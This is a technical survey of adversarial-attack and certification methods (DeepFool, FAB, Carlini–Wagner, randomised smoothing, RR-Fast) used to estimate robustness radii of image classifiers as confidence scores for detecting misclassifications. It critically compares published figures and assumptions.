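Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, do start from the predicted class. Their attack treats the network as linear, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current point, which is initially the image itself.
2. For each rival class, divide the logit gap by its local slope to get the distance to the linearised boundary.
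3. Step to the nearest of these linearised boundaries.
4. If the label has not changed, return to step 1. Otherwise stop and add up the steps.

DeepFool's first round uses the first-order formula from the previous section, and later rounds correct the result. DeepFool then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary.

Each round minimises the length of the next step, but not the distance from the original image. If the steps change direction, the final point may be on a distant part of the boundary. The attack also stops at the first change of label, even if it has gone far past the boundary. This happens with the squared-error score tanh(αr/2) from the previous section. At distance 3/α from the boundary, the first step is about 10/α long and ends about 7/α past the boundary. DeepFool returns 10.2/α, which is a valid upper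 bound but more than three times the true radius.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, though they believe it comes close. On a small CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 3.0% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 3.9% for an older optimisation method and 13% for FGSM, the fast gradient sign method. FGSM moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. The comparison overstates the perturbation FGSM needs, because it used a single step size large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, and a smaller step would have fooled it on most of them.

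### FAB

Croce and Hein designed FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, to stay near the original image. Like DeepFool, it linearises the network at the current point and picks the nearest linearised boundary. It then finds two points on that boundary, the one closest to the current point and the one closest to the original image, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The next point is a weighted average of these two, with a weight of at most 0.1 on the one closest to the original, plus a slight overshoot. DeepFool ignores the pixel limits when it computes a step and clips the values afterwards.

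When the label changes, FAB records the distance, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image, and continues searching from there for a closer point. At the end, it searches the straight line between the original image and the closest point it found. This search takes three steps, each of which estimates where the logit gap reaches zero by interpolating linearly between its values at the two ends. Applied to DeepFool's result in the tanh example, these three steps reduce the distance from 10.2/α to 3.07/α.

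FAB can end at a part of the boundary that isn't the closest, so it restarts from random points near the image. Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, four of them adversarially trained, at five perturbation sizes each. The table gives the average robust accuracy each attack left, and the most by which that accuracy exceeded the best attack's in any single case. Higher figures mean the attack missed more perturbations that others found.

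| Attack | L2 average | L2 worst case | L∞ average | L∞ worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.1% | 91.4 points | 58.8% | 78.1 points |
| Carlini–Wagner | 45.1% | 65.4 points | – | – |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 36.4% | 8.4 points | 46.2% | 20.3 points |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 35.6% | 1.6 points | 45.5% | 17.1 points |

The full method needs a gradient for every logit, so it takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein suggest a version that considers one rival class at a time, starting with the second most likely. This version can overestimate the radius when the nearest boundary belongs to a class with a low logit, like the truck in the earlier linear example.

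### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, combine the two aims of the search, a small perturbation and a changed label, in one quantity to minimise. For a change to any other class, it can be written as

‖δ‖₂² + c × max(f_ŷ(x + δ) − max over j ≠ ŷ of fⱼ(x + δ), 0)

The squared distance follows the implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library. The second term is the logit gap that the perturbation still has to close, and it is zero once another class ties with the original. To keep pixel values valid, the attack writes each as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w.

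The constant c weights closing the gap against staying close. Suppose the gap is g and falls at a constant slope s. Moving a distance t adds t² to the first term and subtracts cst from the second, so the best t is cs/2, capped at g/s, where the gap closes. The attack therefore reaches the boundary only if c is at least 2g/s². Since g and s vary between images, the attack runs a binary search for the smallest c that works on each one.

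If c is too large, the attack overestimates the radius because its first steps take whatever direction closes the gap fastest, regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of that for the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. These figures compare the attack with itself at other settings, so they don't show how close it came to the exact radius.

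The measured radius also depends on two settings of the attack. The first is the confidence parameter κ, which requires the new class's logit to exceed every other logit by at least κ. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) uses κ to produce adversarial images that the network classifies with high confidence, and reports that the perturbations grow as well. For measuring a radius, κ should be zero. The second setting is the target class, since the original attack aims at one chosen class. On MNIST, the average L2 distance was 1.94 for the easiest target class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest.

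Carlini and Wagner treat pixel values as continuous and round them at the end. Ordinary image files store 256 levels per value, about 0.0039 apart. Yan and Weng measured a median L∞ radius of 0.0009 for correct predictions, which is less than a quarter of that gap, so rounding a perturbation of that size would restore the original picture. An attacker would have to find a larger perturbation, but a confidence score can use the unrounded distance because nobody needs to save the altered image.

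### Combining attacks

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius, so taking the smallest distance found by several attacks on an image usually gives a tighter one. Scionis and colleagues built sets of attacks on this principle. They chose the sets using 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks designed to resist attacks, and tested them on 13 other such networks. None of the three attacks above was among the seven they chose from.

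They score a set of attacks by comparing its result with that of the whole pool, where 100% means the two match. On the 13 test networks, their largest sets scored at least 98.4% for L2 and 99.1% for L∞. The pool's result is only an upper bound on the exact radius, so even a score of 100% would leave the gap between them unknown. The results may not carry over to ordinary networks, whose radii are much smaller.

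### Following the gradient

The first-order formula assumes that the gradient at the image points towards the nearest boundary and that the logit gap keeps falling at the same rate along the way. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, tested these assumptions separately. They trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, giving it 200 numbers that summarise each image instead of the pixels. They then searched for each image's closest flip point, the nearest input at which the two classes tie. Several optimisation methods almost always converged to the same point, and one method found closer points for fewer than 5% of the images.

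The first-order formula gave distances that were too small, by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary and by 20 or more for some images farther away. But the gradient's direction was often good enough that when Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed it until the label changed, the distance averaged only 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. For 7% of images, however, the line left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary. The formula's error came mainly from assuming a constant slope, when in this network the slope decreased toward the boundary. In the tanh example, the slope increases toward the boundary, so the formula overestimates the distance. The formula therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, but a search along the gradient gives an upper bound whenever it finds a valid image with a different label.

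Flip points can be hard to find because gradients can vanish or explode. To address this, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Deep learning interpretation*, developed a homotopy method that solves a sequence of problems that gradually turn into the original problem.

Brau and colleagues prove how large the error of a gradient search can be near the boundary. Let t(x) be the L2 distance to the boundary along the gradient direction. It cannot be less than the radius ρ(x). Suppose the gradient differs by at most an angle α from the direction of the shortest path. With a flat boundary, t would then be at most ρ / cos α. If the boundary may also curve away by up to a fraction β of the radius, the limit becomes (1 + β)ρ / cos α. Brau and colleagues set β = cos 2α, which simplifies the factor to 2 cos α. Their preferred value of α is about 43 degrees, which allows β to be about 0.07 and gives

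t(x) / 1.461 ≤ ρ(x) ≤ t(x)

This holds for smooth classifiers and only within some distance of the boundary. That distance depends on how small the gradient gets near the boundary and how quickly it changes, and nobody can calculate these for a realistic network. Brau and colleagues used test images to estimate the distance as 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 network. Of the 852 images within that distance, the lower bound failed for one. CLEVER, an estimate based on gradients at random points near the image, was too high to be a lower bound for 49% of the same images, but it used only 20 gradient evaluations per class instead of the recommended 512,000.

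Farther from the boundary, the gradient search worked much less well than on the ship and plane network. Brau and colleagues took the smallest distance found by three attacks as their reference, which averaged 0.283 over the 5,424 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images for which it was below 0.5. The distances found by a penalty attack similar to Carlini and Wagner's were 2% higher on average, those found by DeepFool 22% higher, and those found by the gradient search 71% higher. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found 6% for the gradient search on the ship and plane network, which had two classes and 200 inputs. The CIFAR-10 network had ten classes and 3,072 inputs, which may explain much of the difference.

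### Lipschitz certificates

A lower bound requires a limit on how fast the logits can change. A network is L-Lipschitz if a perturbation δ never moves its vector of logits by more than L‖δ‖. Under the L2 norm, the gap between two logits can change by at most √2 times as much as the whole vector, which happens when one logit falls and the other rises by the same amount. A perturbation therefore reduces the gap by at most √2 × L‖δ‖₂. The predicted class cannot change before the smallest gap, the logit margin, reaches zero, so

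ρ(x) ≥ logit margin / (√2 × L)

With a margin of 6 and L = 10, the radius is at least 0.42. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the constant for other norms as 2^((p−1)/p), which approaches 2 for L∞.

If L is the same for all images, this certificate ranks them as the logit margin does, so it adds nothing to the margin as a confidence score, though it may still be useful against attackers. It can even reverse the order of the true radii. Inputs A and B from the earlier table had gaps of 6 and 3, and a constant that covers both must be at least A's slope of 3,000. The certified radii are then at most 0.002 for A and 0.001 for B, although B's true radius is 0.005.

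A limit that applies only near the image could rank inputs differently, but it is hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues describe the computed limits for standard pretrained networks as vacuous because L is so large that the certified radius is practically zero. Architectures designed to have a small L are less accurate on ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues also estimate a local value of L from pairs of nearby points, but if this estimate is too low, the guarantee fails for that image.

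### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a certificate without analysing the network's layers. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. If p is the share of copies that receive this label, and p is above one half, the certified L2 radius in its common form is

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

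As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a flat boundary at distance r, noise leaves the image on its original side with probability Φ(r/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for r gives the formula. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, because no other shape with the same vote share lets a smaller perturbation change the majority. Zhang and colleagues credit them with the strongest known L2 radius of this type.

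With σ = 0.25, vote shares of 0.90 and 0.99 give radii of 0.32 and 0.58. For a fixed σ, the radius increases strictly with the vote share, so both rank images in the same order. The radius is therefore a noise-averaged confidence expressed as a distance. Any advantage over MSP would have to come from averaging over noise, and a user could get it from the votes alone.

A more general form also uses the runner-up's share q, giving r = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). It can rank images differently from the common form. When the top two classes have shares of 0.60 and 0.40, both forms give 0.06. When the shares are 0.58 and 0.06, the common form gives 0.05 and the general form gives 0.22. The difference between the two forms resembles that between MSP and the logit margin, and again depends only on outputs, here averaged over noise.

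Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. The two may label the same image differently. The number of noisy copies also limits the ranking. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, one can be 99.9% confident only that the true share is above 0.993, which certifies a radius of 0.62 when σ is 0.25. All images with unanimous votes tie at this value, however far they are from the boundary.

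### Order matters more than distance

A confidence score only needs to rank images correctly, so an attack that overestimated every radius by a factor of three would detect misclassified images as well as the exact radii would. Measurement errors that vary from image to image make detection worse, but moderate ones are tolerable. Suppose the logarithms of the radii follow normal distributions, with a standard deviation corresponding to a factor of 2, and the median for correct predictions is 2.8 times the median for wrong ones. The exact radii then have an AUROC of 0.86. Independent random errors with a typical factor of 1.4 in either direction lower it to 0.83, and errors with a typical factor of 2 lower it to 0.77.

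Errors that depend on the network's confidence are more troublesome. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had very large logits with PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes many small steps to raise the loss within a fixed perturbation size. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the network's robust accuracy under PGD was 90.2%. It fell to 12.9% when they divided the logits by a million, which changes no prediction, and to 2.5% when they also used a larger step size. Under FAB, the original network's robust accuracy was 0.3%. PGD had failed because the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks to zero as the softmax probability approaches 1, so the attack had no gradient to follow. FAB uses gradients of logit gaps, and Croce and Hein prove that its result doesn't change when all logits are multiplied by a positive constant.

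Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) met the same problem with FGSM, which they used in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* to bound the distance to the boundary from above. In networks trained well past their best test loss, gradients away from the boundary were often vanishingly small, and many came out as exactly zero. An estimate with this flaw would assign large radii to images with high MSP, even if a boundary was nearby. It might detect errors quite well, but partly by using information already in MSP.

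Attack benchmarks don't measure how well the estimated distances rank images. Scionis and colleagues base their score on the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, which equals the average distance when large distances are capped and misclassified images count as zero. Two attacks can have the same average but order the images differently. Testing an estimator as a confidence score requires comparing its ranking with a stronger attack's, on both misclassified and correctly classified images. A fast estimator, such as Yan and Weng's RR-Fast, could pass this test even if its distances were far from exact.

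## Fast estimates for use at prediction time

An attack such as FAB or DeepFool runs each image through the network many times, which is acceptable in a study but often too slow for a system that has to score every prediction. Yan and Weng designed two faster estimates of the robust radius, RR-BS and RR-Fast. Ngnawé and colleagues studied an even faster substitute, the logit margin, which is available with every prediction.

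### RR-BS

RR-BS, short for "boundary search", uses the one-step attack FGSM. The attack normally raises the loss for the true label, which is unknown at prediction time, so Yan and Weng use the predicted label ŷ instead. The direction of the attack is

d = sign(∇ₓ CE(x, ŷ))

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_ŷ. Each entry of d is normally +1 or −1, so moving the image to x + td changes every pixel value by t, and the perturbation has an L∞ norm of t. The direction is the same for every t. One backward pass, which computes the gradient, is therefore enough for the whole search. The rest takes only forward passes, which compute the logits:

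1. Start with a small budget r and classify x + rd.
2. While the label stays the same, double r.
3. Once the label changes, classify the image halfway between the last two budgets, and keep the half of the interval in which the label changes.
4. Repeat step 3 until the passes run out.

Yan and Weng allow 25 forward passes for each image. If finding the upper end takes five of them, 19 halvings remain, which narrow the interval to about a millionth of that upper end. The method needs far less precision than this. Ten halvings would locate the crossing to within 0.05% and use nine fewer passes.

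If the label already changes at the starting budget, the algorithm as printed returns that budget, so all images with smaller radii tie. The median radius of wrong predictions on one of Yan and Weng's networks was about 0.00017, so starting at 0.0002 would give more than half of the errors on such a network the same score.

The search also assumes that once the label changes along the line, it stays changed at larger budgets. Suppose the predicted label for a picture of a cat changes to "dog" at 0.0011, back to "cat" at 0.0016 and to "dog" again at 0.003. A search that tests 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 misses the first change, and the bisection between 0.002 and 0.004 converges to 0.003. That value is still an upper bound on the radius, because the label changes there, but it is 2.7 times the distance to the first change on the line.

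The choice of line is probably a bigger source of error. For a linear classifier with two classes, the sign of the gradient is the most damaging direction under L∞, so RR-BS finds the exact radius. In a deep network, the nearest boundary may lie in another direction, and unlike DeepFool and FAB, RR-BS never updates its direction. The gradient search that Brau and colleagues tested on a CIFAR-10 network had the same weakness.

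### RR-Fast

RR-Fast keeps the direction d but replaces the search with a calculation. Along the line x + td, each logit is a function of t alone, hᵢ(t) = fᵢ(x + td). Suppose each logit changes at a constant rate sᵢ. A rival class j then ties with the predicted class when

h_ŷ(0) + t s_ŷ = hⱼ(0) + t sⱼ

Solving for t gives the distance at which the rival catches up:

tⱼ = (h_ŷ(0) − hⱼ(0)) / (sⱼ − s_ŷ)

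The numerator is the logit gap, and the denominator is the rate at which that gap shrinks. If the gap to a rival class isn't shrinking, we treat tⱼ as infinite. The estimated radius is the smallest tⱼ over all rival classes.

Yan and Weng's equation 8 gives the denominator the opposite sign, s_ŷ − sⱼ, and sets negative results to infinity. Taken literally, it would ignore every class whose score is approaching that of the predicted class, so this is presumably a misprint.

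To estimate the rates, Yan and Weng move the image a small distance α along the line, run the network once more and divide each logit's change by α. RR-Fast therefore takes one backward pass and two forward passes in total. Computing all K rates by backpropagation would take K backward passes, because each pass gives the gradient of only one logit.

Here is an example with three classes and a step of 0.001:

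| Class | Logit at x | Logit after the step | Rate of change | Crossing distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 5 | 4 | −1,000 | – |
| Rival 1 | 2 | 2.5 | +500 | 3 / 1,500 = 0.002 |
| Rival 2 | 1 | 1.2 | +200 | 4 / 1,200 ≈ 0.0033 |

The estimated radius is 0.002. RR-Fast doesn't classify the image at that distance, so this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true radius. One more forward pass would show whether the label changes there.

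RR-Fast resembles the first-order formula, which divides each logit gap by its local slope. But RR-Fast uses one direction for all rival classes instead of the worst direction for each. On a linear classifier, it can therefore overestimate the radius but never underestimate it.

### A step longer than the radius

Yan and Weng set the step size α to 0.01. On a normally trained ResNet-18, they report median L∞ radii of 0.00089 for correct predictions and 0.00017 for wrong ones. If α and the radii are on the same scale, the step is about 11 times the first median and 60 times the second, so for most images x + αd lies well past the boundary that RR-Fast is meant to locate.

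Differences in input scaling don't explain this. Many programs standardise images before passing them to the network, by subtracting the mean pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 images scaled from 0 to 1. Yan and Weng don't specify whether their distances apply before or after standardisation. If the step and the medians apply to the same version of the images, the ratios are unchanged. If only the step applies to standardised images, which is the more favourable mixed case, it corresponds to 0.0025 on the original scale, still 2.8 and 15 times the two medians.

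The mismatch between step size and radius is smaller on networks with larger radii. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.001 raised the median radii to 0.0033 and 0.0005, so a step of 0.01 is 3 and 20 times the median, respectively. Yan and Weng compared the speed and accuracy of their estimators on a network trained with RAT, their radius-aware training method, and its radii may be closer to these medians.

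To see what a long step does, write gⱼ(0) for the gap to rival j at the image and gⱼ(α) for the gap after the step. The formula for the crossing distance then becomes

tⱼ = α × gⱼ(0) / (gⱼ(0) − gⱼ(α))

Suppose an image has a gap of 3 that closes at a distance of 0.001. After a step of 0.01, the rival class is ahead by 7, so the gap is −7 and RR-Fast estimates the distance as 0.01 × 3/10 = 0.003. A second image with the same two gaps also gets an estimate of 0.003, even if its label changes at 0.002, twice as far away.

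With a long step, RR-Fast compares the predicted class's lead before the step with the rival's lead after it. If the rival's lead after the step were about the same on every image, the estimate would rank images just as the logit gap does. A shorter step would estimate the slope near the image more accurately. At a slope of 3,000, a step of 0.0001 changes the gap by 0.3, so rounding in 32-bit arithmetic should hardly matter. Another option is forward-mode differentiation, which computes how fast all the logits change along one direction in a single pass, with no step size to choose.

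### How temperature affects the estimates

Temperature scaling doesn't change the exact radius, and the temperature T cancels out of both RR-Fast's crossing formula and the first-order formula. Yan and Weng still treat T as a setting to tune for both RR-BS and RR-Fast. T matters because it can change the direction of the attack.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the predicted class is

∇ₓ CE(x, ŷ) = −Σ pⱼ ∇gⱼ(x), summed over all rivals j ≠ ŷ

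This is a sum of the directions that close the gap to each rival class, weighted by the rival's softmax probability. Temperature rescales the whole sum, which doesn't affect the output of the sign function, but it also changes the rivals' relative probabilities. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the runner-up, while a very high one weights all rivals almost equally. With two classes there is only one rival, so temperature makes no difference apart from rounding.

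The cat picture from the earlier linear example shows how much this can matter. Its logit gap is 2 to dog and 5 to truck, with dual norms of 1 and 10, so the dog boundary is at distance 2 and the truck boundary is at 0.5, which is the radius. Suppose each weight difference has the same size at every pixel value, and the signs of the two differences agree at half of them. At T = 1, dog's probability is about 20 times truck's, which outweighs truck's tenfold larger weights, so the signs in d all match those of dog's weight difference. Along d, the gap to truck doesn't change, because the effects at different pixels cancel, and the gap to dog closes at a distance of 2. Both algorithms therefore return 2, four times the true radius. At T = 3, dog's probability is only 2.7 times truck's, so the signs match truck's weight difference instead, and both algorithms return the correct 0.5.

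A higher temperature can also do harm when the runner-up class has the nearest boundary. It gives eight other classes nearly the same weight as the runner-up, which can turn the attack away from that boundary.

Raising the temperature also avoids two rounding problems by shrinking the predicted class's logit lead over the other classes. At a lead of about 17, MSP rounds to 1. In a standard implementation, the predicted class's logit then drops out of the gradient, and only the other classes' logits determine its direction. At leads of around 100, the other classes' probabilities also round to zero, so the gradient is zero and has no direction.

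Yan and Weng chose T from 15 values between 0.2 and 1,000, taking the one with the lowest AURC on a labeled fifth of the test images. They therefore tuned T for detecting errors, not for estimating distances accurately. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the AURC of both RR-BS and RR-Fast varied less with T than that of ODIN and DOCTOR, two scores based on temperature-scaled softmax outputs. This is plausible because temperature changes only the search direction, not the distance formula. Yan and Weng conclude that users could skip tuning T. Users would still need labels to choose the threshold for rejecting predictions.

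### Speed and accuracy compared

Yan and Weng tested the estimators on one type of network, a WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10 with RAT. Its accuracy was 97.60%. They ran all the methods on two NVIDIA RTX A5000 graphics cards. The errors to detect were the same for every score, so the differences below come only from how each score ranks the images.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC × 1,000 | Images per second |
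|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9373 | 33.76% | 2.36 | 952.4 |
| FAB | 0.9634 | 14.25% | 1.27 | 17.7 |
| DeepFool | 0.9583 | 17.20% | 1.42 | 6.0 |
| RR-BS with FGSM | 0.9585 | 13.68% | 1.60 | 59.6 |
| RR-BS with PGD | 0.9649 | 13.51% | 1.14 | 9.0 |
| RR-Fast | 0.9574 | 16.15% | 1.53 | 824.7 |

Every radius estimate detected errors better than MSP did. RR-Fast was about 47 times as fast as FAB and reduced AURC by 35% relative to MSP. The best estimator, RR-BS with PGD, reduced AURC by 52%, so RR-Fast achieved about two thirds of that reduction with a small fraction of the computation. Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.29 on this scale, because the network makes some errors.

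The linear approximation in RR-Fast seems to have barely reduced detection performance. RR-BS with FGSM searches along the same kind of line without assuming constant rates, but its AUROC was only 0.0011 higher, and its AURC was slightly worse. The long step of 0.01 therefore did not spoil the ranking on this network, though it may have made the estimated distances less accurate.

Using a better attack direction helped more. RR-BS uses PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step, and it lowered AURC from 1.60 to 1.14. FAB, which also corrects its direction as it runs, reached 1.27. Most of the extra time RR-BS takes comes from running a new multi-step attack for each budget. Yan and Weng report that detection was less sensitive to the accuracy of the radius estimate, and that speed may matter more to users. The AUROC figures support the finding about sensitivity, since all five estimates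 lie between 0.957 and 0.965. AURC is a partial exception because it gives extra weight to errors with high confidence scores.

The comparison doesn't show whether the fast estimates rank images in the same order as the stronger attacks, because two scores can have the same AUROC and misrank different images. Yan and Weng don't report the rank correlation between RR-Fast and FAB or the average ratio of their distances.

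Over three runs, the standard deviations in AURC were 0.16 for RR-Fast and 0.07 for FAB, so their AURC difference of 0.26 looks real for this network. But the runs were far from independent. Each randomly split the same 10,000 test images into validation and test sets, and any two sets of 8,000 drawn from those images share about 6,400. Retraining the network could change the results more than changing the split did.

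Yan and Weng applied input pre-processing to MSP. This moves the image slightly in the direction that raises the confidence before the score is computed. They count one forward and one backward pass, but the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as RR-Fast, because the altered image also has to go through the network.

They don't specify whether the timed version of MSP included this step, but the figures suggest that it did. Plain MSP takes a single forward pass, so RR-Fast should take at least twice as long per image, but it took only 15% longer. Fixed overhead, such as the time spent loading images, could also have narrowed the difference. If a backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb, plain MSP would be roughly four times as fast as RR-Fast. By that estimate, RR-Fast still needs little compute, but the amount isn't negligible.

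Pass counts don't fully explain the timings. By the same rule of thumb, RR-BS with FGSM should take about seven times as long as RR-Fast, but it took 14 times as long. On their project page, Yan and Weng describe both algorithms as suitable for real-time use. At 59.6 images per second, RR-BS could keep up with an ordinary video camera, but the test images had only 32 × 32 pixels. Larger images and networks would slow both algorithms down, and neither can run on a model whose gradients the user can't access.

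### The logit margin as a free substitute

The logit margin needs no gradient and no second pass. A user who sees only the softmax probabilities can still recover it, as the logarithm of the ratio between the two highest. Ngnawé and colleagues asked when it can stand in for the radius. Write m(x) for the logit margin at x. They call a network margin-consistent if, for every pair of images,

ρ(x₁) ≤ ρ(x₂) if and only if m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂)

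This condition means that the radius and the logit margin (the gap) rank all images in the same order. The slope may vary between images, but not enough to reverse the order of any pair. The two inputs in the earlier table violate the condition, because A has the larger gap (6 against 3) but B has the larger radius (0.005 against 0.002).

Ngnawé and colleagues were looking for vulnerable predictions, those with a radius of at most ε. They prove that a network is margin-consistent exactly when, for every ε and every finite set of images, some threshold on the logit margin perfectly separates the vulnerable predictions from the rest. If the network is margin-consistent, the logit margin of the vulnerable image with the largest radius works as the threshold. All other vulnerable images have margins no larger than this, and all remaining images have larger ones. If the network is not margin-consistent,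 there are two images where the first has a larger radius but not a larger logit margin. If ε is the second image's radius, only the second is vulnerable, but any margin threshold that flags it also wrongly flags the first.

The theorem implies that on a perfectly margin-consistent network, the radius and the logit margin have the same AUROC, AURC and FPR95 for every task, including misclassification detection. The radius would then be redundant, because the logit margin could replace it.

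No real network meets the condition perfectly, so Ngnawé and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how close networks come to it. This is the share of image pairs that the two scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.75 means the scores agree on 87.5% of pairs, and 0.28 means they agree on 64%.

They tested 32 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, most of them from the public collection RobustBench. They estimated the radius of all 10,000 test images with FAB, without limiting the size of the perturbation. As a check, they compared the share of images that were correct and had radii above 8/255 with the robust accuracy found by AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. They also tested smaller groups of networks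 on ImageNet and with the L2 norm:

| Networks | Number | Kendall correlation | AUROC for vulnerable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 19 | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.96 |

Thirty of the 32 main networks had a correlation of at least 0.68. On those 30, the logit margin detected predictions that were vulnerable at 8/255 with an AUROC of at least 0.93. A threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable predictions also flagged 12% to 33% of the others. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not have systematically higher correlations.

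The two exceptions, at 0.28 and 0.43, came from training methods that Ngnawé and colleagues describe as margin maximisation, which try to enlarge the radius directly. The L2 version of one of them also had the lowest correlation in its group. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern, but RAT also acts on the radius during training, so the logit margin could be a worse substitute for the radius on RAT-trained networks than on most of the networks tested.

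### Why high correlations leave the question open

The AUROC figures in the table measure how well the logit margin finds vulnerable predictions, whether correct or wrong, not how well it finds errors. A high Kendall correlation between the radius and the logit margin does not show that they would detect errors equally well, because the correlation depends on all pairs of predictions, while the AUROC for errors depends only on pairs with one correct and one wrong prediction.

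The TRADES-trained network from the earlier count of vulnerable predictions had an accuracy of 84.92% and a correlation of 0.75 between the two scores, which means the scores order 12.5% of all image pairs differently. The pairs that matter for error detection are those with one correct and one wrong prediction, about 26% of the total. In principle, the two scores could order nearly half of these pairs differently. On a network with 97.60% accuracy, such pairs make up less than 5% of the total, so the same correlation would allow almost any difference in error detection.

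All of these networks were also trained to be robust. Ngnawé and colleagues left out ordinary networks because nearly all of those networks' predictions are vulnerable at the usual budgets, which leaves few safe predictions for a score to identify. That is sensible for their purpose, but someone looking for errors may still care whether a radius is 0.0002 or 0.0009, and these experiments don't show how well the logit margin tracks such differences on an ordinary network.

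Kalita and Singh prove a general result that does apply to ordinary networks. A change to an image can alter its label only if the logit margin is no larger than the change in the predicted class's logit plus the largest change in any rival's logit. In the worked example for RR-Fast, these changes were 1 and 0.5, which total less than the margin of 3, so the step could not change the label. If perturbations of a given size moved the logits by similar amounts on all images, labels would change mainly on images with small margins, and ranking images by margin would already put those lowest.

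### The local-isometry hypothesis

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that training for robustness makes the logit margin follow the radius because robust networks nearly preserve distances. If the layers that turn an image into features act as a local isometry up to scale, distances between nearby images are a constant κ times the distances between their features. The boundary point nearest to an image would then correspond to the nearest boundary point in feature space, and the radius would be κ times the distance to the boundary in feature space.

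The step from feature distance to logit margin is simpler. The last layer is linear, so the two are proportional if all its weight differences have the same norm. The norms vary in practice, but correcting for this on 26 of the networks changed the Kendall correlation by at most 0.04. The logit margin is therefore a good substitute for distance in feature space, and any serious disagreement between the margin and the radius must arise in the earlier layers.

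To support the hypothesis, Ngnawé and colleagues measured how far each image's features moved when FAB moved the image across the boundary. This feature distance correlated with both the radius and the logit margin. The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish the cause, because the same correlations would be expected in any network where the radius and the margin rank images similarly. A network that compresses 3,072 pixel values into a few hundred features can't be a strict isometry, so the hypothesis requires it to preserve distances only in directions perpendicular to the boundary.

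The constant κ also has to be the same for all images. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a limit on how fast the logits can change is not enough. Suppose a perturbation of size t can lower the logit margin by at most 1,000t. An image with a radius of 0.002 can then have any margin up to 2, and one with a radius of 0.004 any margin up to 4. The first could have a margin of 1.5 and the second a margin of 0.5, in which case ranking them by margin would reverse their ranking by radius.

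*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) relates the radius of a correct prediction to its logit margin divided by a local limit on the slope. Its training method acts on both the margin and the slope. To reduce sensitivity, it penalises the divergence D between the softmax probabilities for an image and for a perturbed copy. By a standard inequality, the absolute changes in the probabilities then add up to at most √(2D), which is 0.2 when D is 0.02. This limits the average response to random perturbations, but the radius depends on the worst direction. The method is therefore not guaranteed to make slopes more equal across images, and the logit margin could still rank the images wrongly.

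Ngnawé and colleagues also warn about training a network long after it fits all its training images. The features of each class then tend to collapse towards a single point, which is called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all images of a class would have the same features and logit margin, whatever their radii. Real networks do not collapse completely, and Ngnawé and colleagues think the remaining deviations from the class average carry the information about distance. They did not test how the correlation between logit margin and radius changes as training continues.

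### Learning a pseudo-margin

For the two networks with low correlations, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small second network to predict the radius from the features. It has five layers of 512 units and returns a number between 0 and 1, which they call a pseudo-margin. They used an attack to estimate the radii of 5,000 training images, kept 1,000 images for validation, and trained the network to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and those estimates.

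| Network | Score | Kendall correlation | AUROC for vulnerable predictions | Safe predictions flagged when catching 95% of vulnerable ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exception | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| First exception | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| Second exception | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Second exception | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

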